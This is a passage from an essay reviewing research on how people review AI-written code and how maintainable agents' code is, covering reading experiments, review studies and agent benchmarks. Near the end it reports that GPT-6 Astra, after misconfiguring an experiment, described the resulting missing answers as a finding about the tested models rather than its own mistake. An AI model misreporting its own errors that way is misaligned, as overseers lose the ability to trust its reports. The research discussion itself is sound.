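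Because the same people changed over time, this is better evidence that design teaching affects what readers take in. But the students chose the course, and may already have been more interested in how programs fit together. Another limitation is that the study measured memory, and a reader can remember a line without noticing that it is wrong. Davies cites Stone, Jordan and Wright (1990), who found that training in structured programming improved debugging, so his finding of no overall gain may not generalize.

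A third experiment suggests that people learn simple plans fairly early. Davies gave 45 programmers Pascal programs with a gap and several fragments to choose from to fill it. Novices with two months of Pascal chose fragments that broke the plan about as often as fragments that followed it. Students who had finished a nine-month course chose fragments that followed the plan about as often as professionals and teachers who had used Pascal regularly for more than two years. If the knowledge that separates good reviewers from poor ones takes a decade to build, it must be mostly something other than these simple plans.

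These experiments also do not show how people should gain design knowledge. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection doubted that anyone could review what they could not build. Robins and colleagues, however, quote Winslow's (1996) review of teaching research, which found that skill in writing programs is barely related to skill in reading them. If that holds beyond beginners, building software is not enough to make someone good at reading it, and reading may need to be taught separately.

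### Where expertise gets in the way

Thinking about what a program does can make it harder to answer questions about how it does it. In a 1984 experiment, Adelson gave 42 novices and 42 experts (teaching assistants) a flowchart and then the program it described. One program drew a rectangular field of characters with a border around it. An abstract flowchart described the result, and a concrete one showed the steps. Some questions were about the result, such as whether the field was wider than it was long, and others were about the procedure, such as which border the program filled in first.

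*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reports that experts had difficulty in one combination, and novices could outperform them, when an abstract flowchart was followed by a concrete question. The flowchart had reinforced the experts' preference for remembering a program's purpose rather than its steps.

A reviewer of the payment change could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent had written `attempt == 3` instead of `attempt == 2`. The attempts only go up to 2, so after the last timeout the function would return nothing instead of passing on the error, and the shop might treat an unpaid order as paid. A beginner who counts through the loop has a good chance of catching this, but an expert who recognises a retry at a glance and moves on to worrying about double charges might miss it.

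Détienne saw something similar when experts debugged a program that somebody else had written. They struggled to find some errors because they strongly expected a particular value in the code and did not check whether it was there. She thinks this is more likely when people read their own programs, since they have firm ideas about what they wrote. Developers who review code from an agent they have just instructed may be in a similar position, because they expect to find what they asked for.

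Good readers seem to know when to trace code instead of guessing what it does. Détienne describes an experiment she ran with Soloway in which experts worked through the code with actual values whenever they wanted to check for unforeseen interactions, even in conventional programs. Their examples were programs that compute an average, where a loop and a counter often interfere with each other. This suggests that experienced readers still need to read line by line, but experience helps them choose where to do it.

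Interactions are hard to trace when the parts are far apart. Letovsky and Soloway showed that programs are difficult to understand when they contain "delocalized plans", whose pieces are scattered through the code. The shop's three layers of retries are an example, and a pull request adds to the difficulty by showing only the piece that changed. Expertise may help less than expected with tracing interactions. In *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, people studied a database program for 35 minutes and then answered questions about it. Experts scored higher than novices on static information (5.00 against 4.36), but no higher on dynamic information, which concerns how the parts interact as the program runs.

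### Why reviewers misjudge what they have understood

Reviewers who lack the knowledge to spot a fault could still ask for help if they realised they did not understand the change. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that this is hard to realise when reviewing AI-written code. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably not work. A reviewer who receives a working change from an agent has no such check on their understanding. The tests pass whether or not the reviewer understands the code, and approving it takes one click.

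The reviewer therefore has to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research that people do this badly. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand how mechanisms work in far more detail than they do, and the gap is wider for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. The original study tested students on devices such as sewing machines, can openers and photocopiers, but Spinellis thinks the same could well apply to algorithms, designs and the way parts of a program interact. For example, most programmers feel sure they know what a retry does, but far fewer could say, without stopping to work it out, what the customer's bank statement will show if the first answer gets lost.

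He also relies on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that people with little competence tend to overestimate it because judging a performance takes the same skill as producing one. He infers that junior programmers run a greater risk of accepting faulty AI-written code. The effect gives this inference less support than it seems to, because the same pattern can appear even when the least able are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. If everyone in a group guesses that they are better than 60% of the others, the lowest quarter, who on average beat only about 12%, will overestimate themselves by nearly 50 points, and the highest quarter will underestimate themselves by nearly 30. Juniors may still be at greater risk simply because they know less about what can go wrong.

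Human authors make mistakes through slips, tiredness, misremembered rules or misunderstandings of the task, and Spinellis thinks a reviewer, especially an experienced one, can often catch these by thinking differently from the author. A language model, he adds, produces probable continuations, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' practitioners described the same surface plausibility.

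The experiments on plans suggest how plausible-looking code might mislead an experienced reader. The agent's function has the loop, the familiar names and the tidy handling of the last failure, which are all beacons for a competent retry. They bring the whole plan to mind, including the parts the agent left out, so the reader may credit the code with precautions it does not contain. That inference was often reasonable when a person wrote the code, because someone who wrote such a neat retry had probably dealt with payments before. A model can produce code that looks just as experienced without taking this shop's payments into account at all. The older studies did not test readers on AI-written code, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Conventional code is also easier to understand, and much of it is correct, so trusting its appearance may often save time and do little harm.

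Spinellis's last point is automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much and check less for themselves. Research in several safety-critical fields found that people accept wrong recommendations and miss problems the system did not flag. A reviewer of the payment change makes the first error by approving the unsafe loop, and the second by not asking about the other layers, which the agent never mentioned. Spinellis does not measure how strongly the bias affects code reviewers.

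Reviewers can restore part of the missing check by making a prediction before they approve. For the payment change, they could write down how many charges the customer will see if the payment company takes the money but its response never arrives. Reviewers who can't give a number learn that they don't yet understand the change, however familiar it looked. But thinking of the lost response takes the design knowledge that the line-by-line reader lacked.

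## What do experiments show about who finds the faults?

A reviewer may notice the double charge in the payment change because of design skill, system knowledge or effort. Design skill here means general knowledge that applies across programs, system knowledge is knowledge of one codebase, such as the shop's, and effort is the time and attention a reviewer gives to a change.

Design skill, knowledge of the codebase and time for review often go together. An engineer who has worked on the shop for ten years knows its code, has probably learned a good deal about design, and may get more time for difficult reviews. If she finds more faults than a new colleague, we can't tell why from the comparison alone. The cause matters because a manager can give reviewers more time tomorrow and teach them a codebase within weeks, but design skill may take years to build.

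Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000) applied a psychological theory of group performance to software reviews in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*. They identified individuals' task expertise as the main factor in how well a review detects defects. The paper offers propositions and a research programme, so this is a prediction for experiments to test. Task expertise could mean design skill, knowledge of the system, or both.

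### Knowing the code

Czerwonka and colleagues reported a rise in useful comments at Microsoft as reviewers got to know a part of the code, which reflects growing system knowledge. Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied the same pattern in more detail in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*. They asked seven Microsoft developers to rate comments on their own changes, labelled several hundred more comments by hand, then trained a classifier and ran it on 1.5 million comments from five projects. People reviewing a file for the first time made useful comments 32–37% of the time, compared with 65–71% for people who had reviewed it before. The gains levelled off after about five reviews.

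Having edited the file before helped less. On the search engine Bing, 71% of comments from reviewers who had edited the file were useful, compared with 60% from those who hadn't. On the email server Exchange, the shares were 63% and 62%. Reviewers who had edited a file ten times did no better than those who had edited it once. In four of the five projects, comments also became more useful over a reviewer's first year at the company and then stayed about the same. This is weak evidence about design skill, because a new hire may have twenty years of experience from elsewhere.

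The classifier's best sign of a useful comment was that the author changed the code within a line of it afterwards. Authors did not count questions as useful, and newcomers to a file ask a lot of them, so part of the rise in usefulness after a first review probably comes from reviewers asking fewer questions. Authors mostly valued discussion of design, but they dismissed comments about work for a later development cycle. If a reviewer had said that the shop should record the tax with every sale, the author might well have answered "not now", and the comment would have counted as not useful.

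Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, got a different result from an open-source project. They sorted 2,500 review comments by hand, scored them using developers' ratings of each kind of comment, and looked for links between the scores and 15 characteristics of the reviewer and the change. Neither how often a reviewer had reviewed the file nor the share of it they had written had a detectable link to the scores. Coding experience had the strongest positive link.

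Turzo and Bosu measured coding experience by counting the files a reviewer had submitted to that same project, so this result may reflect system knowledge rather than general skill. A veteran engineer making a first contribution would score close to zero. The count also correlated so closely with the number of reviews a person had done that they dropped the number of reviews from the model, so the benefit may come from practice at reviewing. The model explained very little of the variation in usefulness (a pseudo-R² of 0.026, where 0 means that it explains nothing).

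Knowledge of the file did matter in Turzo and Bosu's other analysis, which compared kinds of comment. Reviewers who had written more of a file were more likely to point out a functional defect than to start a discussion. The Microsoft researchers looked at one characteristic at a time, so some of the gain they credit to knowing a file may come from knowing the whole project. Both studies mainly measure system knowledge, at different scales, and neither supports using years as a stand-in for ability. In the open-source project, people who had been around longer made slightly less useful comments, which Turzo and Bosu traced to casual contributors who had joined long ago and done little since.

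### Time spent looking

In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) studied the role of effort in 340 reviews, 101 of them code reviews, at a Nuremberg site of the telecoms company Lucent. Reviewers prepared alone, then met to log the defects. When preparation time for a code review was one standard deviation higher, the number of defects found was 0.56 standard deviations higher, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the preparation time therefore less than doubled the defects found. The size of the code had no significant direct effect.

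Laitenberger and colleagues illustrate the ceiling with a simple model. If each of *k* reviewers independently has a chance *p* of noticing a given defect, then the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 40%, one reviewer has a 40% chance of finding the defect, two have a 64% chance, three 78% and five 92%. Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before.

The model uses the same *p* for every reviewer, but a reviewer's skill would affect it. Suppose an engineer who knows about safe retries has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle design fault, and anyone else has a 5% chance. It would then take ten of the others to match her, and if their chance were zero, no number of them would find the fault.

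The Lucent data cannot show whether real reviewers differ this much, because Laitenberger and colleagues did not measure the reviewers' expertise. They describe the reviewers as highly experienced and say they could count as experts on what they were reviewing. When all the reviewers are experts, their expertise varies little, so effort will appear to be what matters. The link between effort and defects found may also run partly the other way, since a reviewer who keeps finding defects has a reason to keep reading.

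### Finding faults in code that a machine wrote

All of that work predates coding agents or does not cover them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted faults in code that people had written themselves, had produced with an AI chatbot, or had never seen. The 35 participants, who were students, academic staff and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method unaided and another with the chatbot, and read only the description of a third. One method removed the last line break from a text, one turned percentages into grades, and one calculated invoices.

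Participants did not know that they would later have to search for faults. The experimenter then put faults into the code by hand, for example by shifting a number by one, reversing a condition or changing a plus to a minus. Each method that a participant had produced contained four faults, and the method they had not seen contained five.

| | Written unaided | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen before |
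|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Finds credited to memory of the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |
| Marked places that held no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

A person reviewing an agent's change to somebody else's part of the system is closest to the last column. Two of the three unseen methods were AI-generated. Developers who check work they have just requested are closer to the middle column. Prompting and testing evidently teach people something about the result, though less than writing it does. Participants who used the chatbot saved about ten minutes and spent only half a minute longer searching for faults, but they also missed more of them.

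The differences between the columns measure knowledge of the particular code, and much of that knowledge was memory. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may have tested recall as much as understanding. A participant who remembers typing a minus sign can see that a plus is wrong without understanding the invoice rules.

The experiment's comparison of participants comes closer to measuring general skill. Participants rated their own coding proficiency from one to five, and each step up was associated with about 37% less time per fault found. Each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% *more* time, so in this model one step of proficiency offsets roughly nine years of experience. The experience figure compares people with equal self-ratings, and someone who took fifteen years to reach a four may differ from someone who took three. Students may also have had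 more recent practice with short exercises. When the researchers left out the unseen code and added participants' ratings of their own understanding, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of proficiency was almost unchanged.

The finding about proficiency is the more robust of the two, but participants rated their own general coding proficiency with a single number. That number does not separate skill at dividing a system into parts from speed at tracing a loop. Tracing was the more useful skill for finding the faults in this experiment, because each fault sat inside a single method. The faults were more like mistakenly writing `attempt == 3` in the payment function than like the double charge.

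In an unplanned analysis, participants who had put less effort into writing the code, by copying the task description into the chat and keeping most of what it returned, were also slower to find faults later. One participant described the attitude as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

The evidence is mixed on Spinellis's argument that reviewers misjudge their own understanding. People who rated their understanding of their solution one step higher found faults about 20% faster, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings reported no difference in understanding between the code they had written and the code they had prompted, although the group as a whole was clearly worse at finding faults in the prompted code.

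The chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, a small model by current standards, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. An agent that writes a change across many files would leave its user with much less to remember. It might also write code closer to what the user expected, which would make the faults easier to see. Oertel and colleagues raise the second possibility, but their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

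### Does an AI label change how people review?

Reviewers might make up for unfamiliar code by looking harder when they know a machine wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with an eye tracker and 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, in which some passages had a label naming a fictional AI tool and the prompt it had supposedly received. People had written all the code, and the researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with its label and others saw it without.

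The label made people look at code for longer, especially harder code. They spent about five more seconds (33%) on a six-line passage with nested conditions and about 15 more seconds (60%) on a 25-line one. The distance their eyes moved in each jump did not change. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading and long ones suggest scanning, so the researchers concluded that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly, although several participants had said they were being more thorough.

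This experiment measured only effort. Khojah and colleagues planted faults and poor design in the files, including duplicated code and unneeded features, but they told participants that their performance would not be scored, and they did not count what participants found. It is therefore unknown whether participants found anything more in the additional seconds.

The interviews suggest that experience with AI tools affects what people look for. Twelve of the 32 said that they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One game developer said that strange complexity in a human colleague's code would suggest a hidden reason, but in an AI's code it would just look strange. Fourteen people used the prompt, some of them as a specification to check the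 code against. This check would catch an agent that misread its instructions, but it would miss the refund fault, which was in the instructions themselves.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked people to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real security holes in Java programs. After they screened out careless responses, 79 master's students and 14 professionals remained. The experiment shows which fixes people prefer and what people with different backgrounds pay attention to, but not who finds faults, because the researchers had confirmed that all the fixes worked.

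Students cited security as a reason for their choices in 49% of answers, and professionals in 27%. Professionals mentioned good coding practices, such as sensible names, in 14% of answers, compared with 3% for students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals trusted the statement that both fixes had passed the tests and moved on to other qualities. If so, their approach was sensible for reliable tests but would risk overlooking faults that the tests miss. The professionals gave no sign of caring more about broader design. They cited the structure and organisation of the code in one of 56 answers, and students in 27 of 316, a difference too small to mean much with so few professionals.

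After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that one of the fixes came from a human. People abandoned their first choice 17% of the time when they learned that an AI had written it, and 6% of the time when they believed that a human had. The whole difference came from students. Professionals switched in two of 28 cases under either label. Experience may make people judge code on its contents, but 14 people are too few to establish that.

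### An experiment on design skill itself

None of these studies isolates the effect of design skill on reviewing AI-written code. The Microsoft and open-source studies mostly measure knowledge of the system, the Lucent and eye-tracking studies measure effort, and Oertel and colleagues vary how well people know a short method. Davies did isolate design training, but with students and tiny human-written programs. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still listed as future work controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' thinking and skills.

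The missing experiment would need a better measure of skill than years of experience or self-ratings. Researchers could describe several unrelated systems to each reviewer, ask what would go wrong under certain conditions, and have graders score the answers without knowing who wrote them. Davies's students chose their own course, so a stronger experiment would randomly assign people to a design course or another course of equal length.

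Everyone would then review changes that a current coding agent had made to a codebase new to all of them. Half would first spend a day working in that codebase, so that knowledge of the system would vary separately from skill. Everyone would have the same amount of time for each review. Some changes would contain a local fault such as a reversed condition, some a design fault such as the unsafe retry, and some no fault. The changes without faults are essential for measuring false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every fault.

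Researchers should count something as a design fault only if they can make it do damage, for example by losing the payment company's response and counting the charges, or by raising the tax and processing an old refund. If a panel of experts decides by taste, reviewers who share that taste will score well whether or not the code would ever cause trouble. All the changes should pass the tests that the agent wrote, since those changes are the ones that reach a human.

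Such a study would have to be larger than the ones above. Suppose that less skilled reviewers find 30% of the design faults and more skilled ones 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

independent attempts at a fault. One person's attempts are not independent, because a good reviewer tends to do well on all of them. With eight design faults each and a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's attempts, the requirement comes to about 27 reviewers per group, or 54 in all. Testing whether system knowledge changes the size of the gap takes roughly four times as many people for an effect just as large, so more than 200. A large software company could find them, but it would have to give up several days of their work.

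If design skill matters in its own right, then among reviewers who spent the day in the codebase, the skilled group should still find more of the design faults but have little or no lead in finding the reversed conditions. If the lead on design faults disappeared after that day, general skill would mostly have been a substitute for knowing the system, and companies would gain more from keeping the same people reviewing the same code than from hiring better designers.

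## How well designed and maintainable is AI-written code?

Reviewers gain little from being able to spot design faults if coding agents rarely make them. It is hard to tell how often agents do, because maintainability is about how easy the code will be to change in the future. Researchers therefore either count features of the current code that should make later changes harder, or observe what happens when someone makes those changes.

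### What the measures catch and miss

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. It starts at one and adds one for every loop, condition or error handler, so the shop's `with_tax` scores 1, and `charge_card`, with its unsafe retry, scores 4. Scores above 10 usually worry engineers. Cognitive complexity, a newer variant, also adds points for nesting, because a condition inside a loop inside another condition is harder to follow than the same three one after another. Both measure how hard a function is to read, so neither detects the double charge, which is in a short, readable function.

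*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured duplication with SonarQube, a code checker that usually counts a block as duplicated only if it repeats at least ten statements in a row, or 100 words and symbols. The shop's three copies of `price * 1.20` are far too short to count. A stricter tool would flag them and rate the version with `with_tax` as better, despite its refund fault.

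Static-analysis tools read code without running it and warn about possible bugs, possible security holes and untidy code. Some warnings are false alarms. The number of warnings also rises as a program grows, even if the code gets no worse.

Another approach is to measure how much new code developers rewrite within a few weeks. Heavy rewriting may mean that the code was wrong, or that its author was trying out ideas. Little rewriting is just as ambiguous, because developers also leave code alone when they are afraid to change it.

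The most direct test of maintainability is to ask for a change to the code and see whether it works. This takes a lot of work, and the result depends on who makes the change and what the change is. For example, the design of a shop's software may make it easy to raise the tax rate but hard to add a separate rate for each country when the shop starts selling abroad.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

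He and colleagues used these counts to study what happened to open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. (The study of one company's review queue, also with He as first author, is a separate paper.) They identified 806 projects by the settings files that Cursor users can leave in a repository, and dated adoption by the first such file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and a similar pattern of activity beforehand.

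The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If complexity rises by 50% in the projects that adopt Cursor and by 10% over the same months in comparable projects, only the excess counts as Cursor's effect. This works if complexity in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. The trends were parallel in the months before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

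| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not statistically significant) |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not statistically significant) |
| Cognitive complexity of the whole project | +41.6% |

Adopters made 55% more commits in the first month and about 15% more in the second, and at first they added three to five times as many lines. After two months, the gains were no longer significant. The rises in warnings and complexity persisted in monthly estimates up to six months after adoption.

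Much of the rise reflects the amount of code, because the counts are totals for a whole project. He and colleagues also modelled how size, speed and quality affect one another from month to month. With the size of the codebase held constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. That figure is a better guide than the 42% to whether the agent's code was harder to follow than other code of the same length. Even the 9% may partly reflect adopters attempting more complicated features.

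The same model links higher complexity to slower work later, but this effect cannot explain why the early gain in speed vanished, because complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel it. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. The gain was still visible in months when developers were editing their Cursor settings.

The projects used models from 2024 and 2025, and nearly half of them may also have used other AI tools. Volunteers can also skip the reviews and tests that a company might require. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, whether an agent improves or damages code depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review, so an average across 806 projects could hide improvement in some and damage in others.

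### Agents that extend their own code

An agent working in an established project inherits a structure that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents start from scratch. It contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent first writes a program from a description of what it should do. At each later stage, it gets a new requirement and has to extend its own code, without seeing the tests or remembering the earlier conversation.

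One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by the structure of the code, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the program in the first stage, instead of isolating the language-specific parts, has to undo that later. This is close to Parnas's test for a division into modules, since the agent must guess which decisions will change.

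The researchers scored two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they first give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with complexity above 10, divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with complexity 3 and 16 lines, and one large function with complexity 15 and 64 lines. The small functions have a mass of 12 each, or 120 in total, and the large one also has a mass of 120, so erosion is 0.5. A new feature needs 36 lines and five more conditions. If the agent adds them to the large function, its mass grows to 20 × 10 = 200 and erosion rises to 0.63. If the agent puts them in a separate function, erosion falls to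 0.43.

Across 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, agents mostly squeezed new code into existing functions. Erosion rose over the stages in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one command-line program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Seven options each had a pair of nearly identical branches, and the agent never moved the common part into a shared function.

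Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, against 0.34 and 0.19 for the human projects. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about the same as famous ones, so the gap does not come from comparing agents with elite teams. Human code also decays, but less consistently, with erosion rising in 53% of the projects.

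The comparison is imperfect because the agents were writing small new programs, many of which read long lists of options, with little instruction beyond solving the problem. A stage in the benchmark and a commit in a real project are also different amounts of work, so the finding that agents' code erodes about five times faster per step is rough. The gap in levels is wide enough to remain after large allowances for these differences.

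No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, in 14.8% of stages. The share of stages in which agents got the main features right fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled. Bad code structure may partly explain the decline, but the later stages also require more, and the hidden tests cover unusual cases that agents must infer from the descriptions.

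### Have newer models closed the gap?

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by a data company that helps fund the benchmark, had added several newer models by November 2026. This is a selection, with the human projects for comparison:

| Model and effort setting | Stages passed in full | Main features right | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
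| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, extra-high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5.1, extra-high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 473 human projects | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

AI-written code has become much less verbose. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes code about as lean as the human average, or leaner. Erosion has not improved in the same way, and at medium effort the newer models do worse on it than GPT-5.5 did. The record for stages passed in full has risen from 29 to 32 out of 196.

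The effort setting makes a large difference to code structure. Raising it from medium to extra-high cut Opus 5.5's erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 and increased its cost from $0.99 to $4.17 per stage, but did not increase the share of stages passed in full. A team could therefore pay for tidier code from the same model, but the improvement would not show in its test results.

Part of the difference between rows on the leaderboard may come from the instructions the models were given. The leaderboard does not list the instructions for each run, and some of the older rows match runs in which the researchers had asked for clean code. It also has no results for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Snorkel AI lists another benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, that tests design more directly by having agents write libraries for other agents to use. Opus 5.5 has the best score on it, 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 47.5%.

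The strongest evidence on the other side is the *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) from Every, a technology media company. It concerns the live collaboration system of Proof, a document service whose repeated crashes kept users from their work. Patches alone would not have fixed the system, because its architecture was at fault. Two senior engineers rewrote it from a frozen copy of the code and scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Opus 4.8 scored 63, and Opus 4.7 scored 33.5.

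If that result holds up, the best models could redesign a faulty system about as well as a senior engineer by June 2026. But it covers only one system and two people, and someone had already decided that the system needed a new architecture. In the long sequences of small additions in *SlopCodeBench*, the agent has to notice this for itself. *agent copy pasta*, an earlier post by the benchmark's lead author, described agents as "exceptionally lazy" and found that they did not reorganise their code when they should have. Fable 5.1's erosion score suggests that this habit has weakened but not disappeared. An engineer who can tell when a system needs a redesign may therefore still be useful, even where the agent can carry it out.

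Field data might show whether people accept newer models' code more readily. In June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely quoted coding benchmark. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing 297 of those users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), which was not statistically significant. Five other model upgrades in 2026 produced an average change of −0.9 points, also not significant.

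Better models may still write more acceptable code, since Hua's data suggest that merging is a poor test of it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. In the weeks before the upgrades, developers who were about to switch models already merged 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so a better model could raise that rate by at most 5.5 points. Other high acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. He et al. cite a finding that 83.8% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code were merged, which is much stronger evidence of acceptable code if someone other than the author made the decision.

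Epoch AI, a research group, avoided this problem by having people grade how well models did its own work, against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that call for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models instead of a mistake in its own set-up.

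Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

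Neither round tested software design, and research planning may draw on different abilities. But the agents in *SlopCodeBench* also settled for a first attempt when they kept adding branches to the function they already had. Epoch has partly handed over only one task, making a basic chart, for which a single attempt is usually enough.

### Do agents need good design?

All of this may matter less if people no longer maintain the code. At the retreat Verraes attended, one camp thought agents had made tidy code unnecessary, and another thought agents benefit from it too.

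The second camp had several reasons. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so bloated code leaves less room for what it needs to see, and it costs more to process. When an agent cannot fix a fault, a person who has never seen the code will have to, and will need the code to be well structured. Verraes adds that if agents solve the easy problems, the ones left for people will be the hardest and most damaging.

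The same camp feared that agents would copy bad patterns, and *Generative AI in Software Engineering*, an essay from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes how bad code could lead to more bad code. An agent adds slightly more code than the task needs, including a few unrequested helper functions. The next agent has to infer the system's purpose from this larger, more cluttered code and adds more redundant code, until neither people nor agents can follow it. The essay offers no data and concedes that few large systems yet exist that agents mostly built and maintained. *SlopCodeBench* provides some data. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the stages while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%, so the decay came mainly from agents repeating what was already there.

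This shows that agents make structure worse, but the first camp could accept that and still ask what harm it does. The answer depends on whether agents fail more often in badly structured code. Orlanski and colleagues came close to testing this when they repeated the benchmark with three models under two other sets of instructions. One set listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code.

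| Model | Instructions | Erosion | Stages passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Solve the problem | 0.64 | 11.2% |
| | Avoid bad habits | 0.42 | 11.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.55 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Solve the problem | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| | Avoid bad habits | 0.28 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.39 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Solve the problem | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| | Avoid bad habits | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan first | 0.29 | 8.2% |

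Both sets of instructions produced cleaner code. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code less eroded than the average human project. In most cases the code started out cleaner but decayed at about the same rate as before. None of these runs passed more stages, and GPT-5.5 passed 18 of the 196 instead of 29, which suggests that agents need good structure less than people do.

This favours the first camp, but only for a short series of changes. The problems have at most eight stages, and many practitioners would say that poor structure starts to cause trouble well after the eighth change. The instructions may also have distracted the models from the unusual cases that the tests cover, which would lower the test scores even if the better structure helped. Low erosion also does not guarantee a good design, since an agent can split a tangled function into ten tangled pieces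 and get an erosion score of zero.

A cleaner test would keep the instructions the same and vary the code. Researchers could take two programs that behave identically, one well structured and one not, and have many copies of the same agent make the same series of changes to each. Any difference in failures or cost would come from the structure. The test could also run for fifty changes instead of eight.

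Verraes bets on quality without waiting for such evidence. He reasons that teams that invest in quality gain a large advantage if they are right, and can drop the extra checks at little cost if they are wrong. Teams that neglect it only save some money if they are right, and face expensive repairs if they are wrong.

The bet is reasonable, but it has a running cost that he leaves out. In *SlopCodeBench*, the two sets of quality instructions raised the cost of each stage by about 12%. Suppose that a team pays 12% more for every change to keep its code tidy, and that an untidy team's changes each cost a fraction *g* of the original price more than the one before. After *N* changes, the tidy team has paid an extra 0.12*N* and the untidy team an extra *gN*(*N* − 1)/2. The two are equal when

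*N* = 1 + 0.24/*g*

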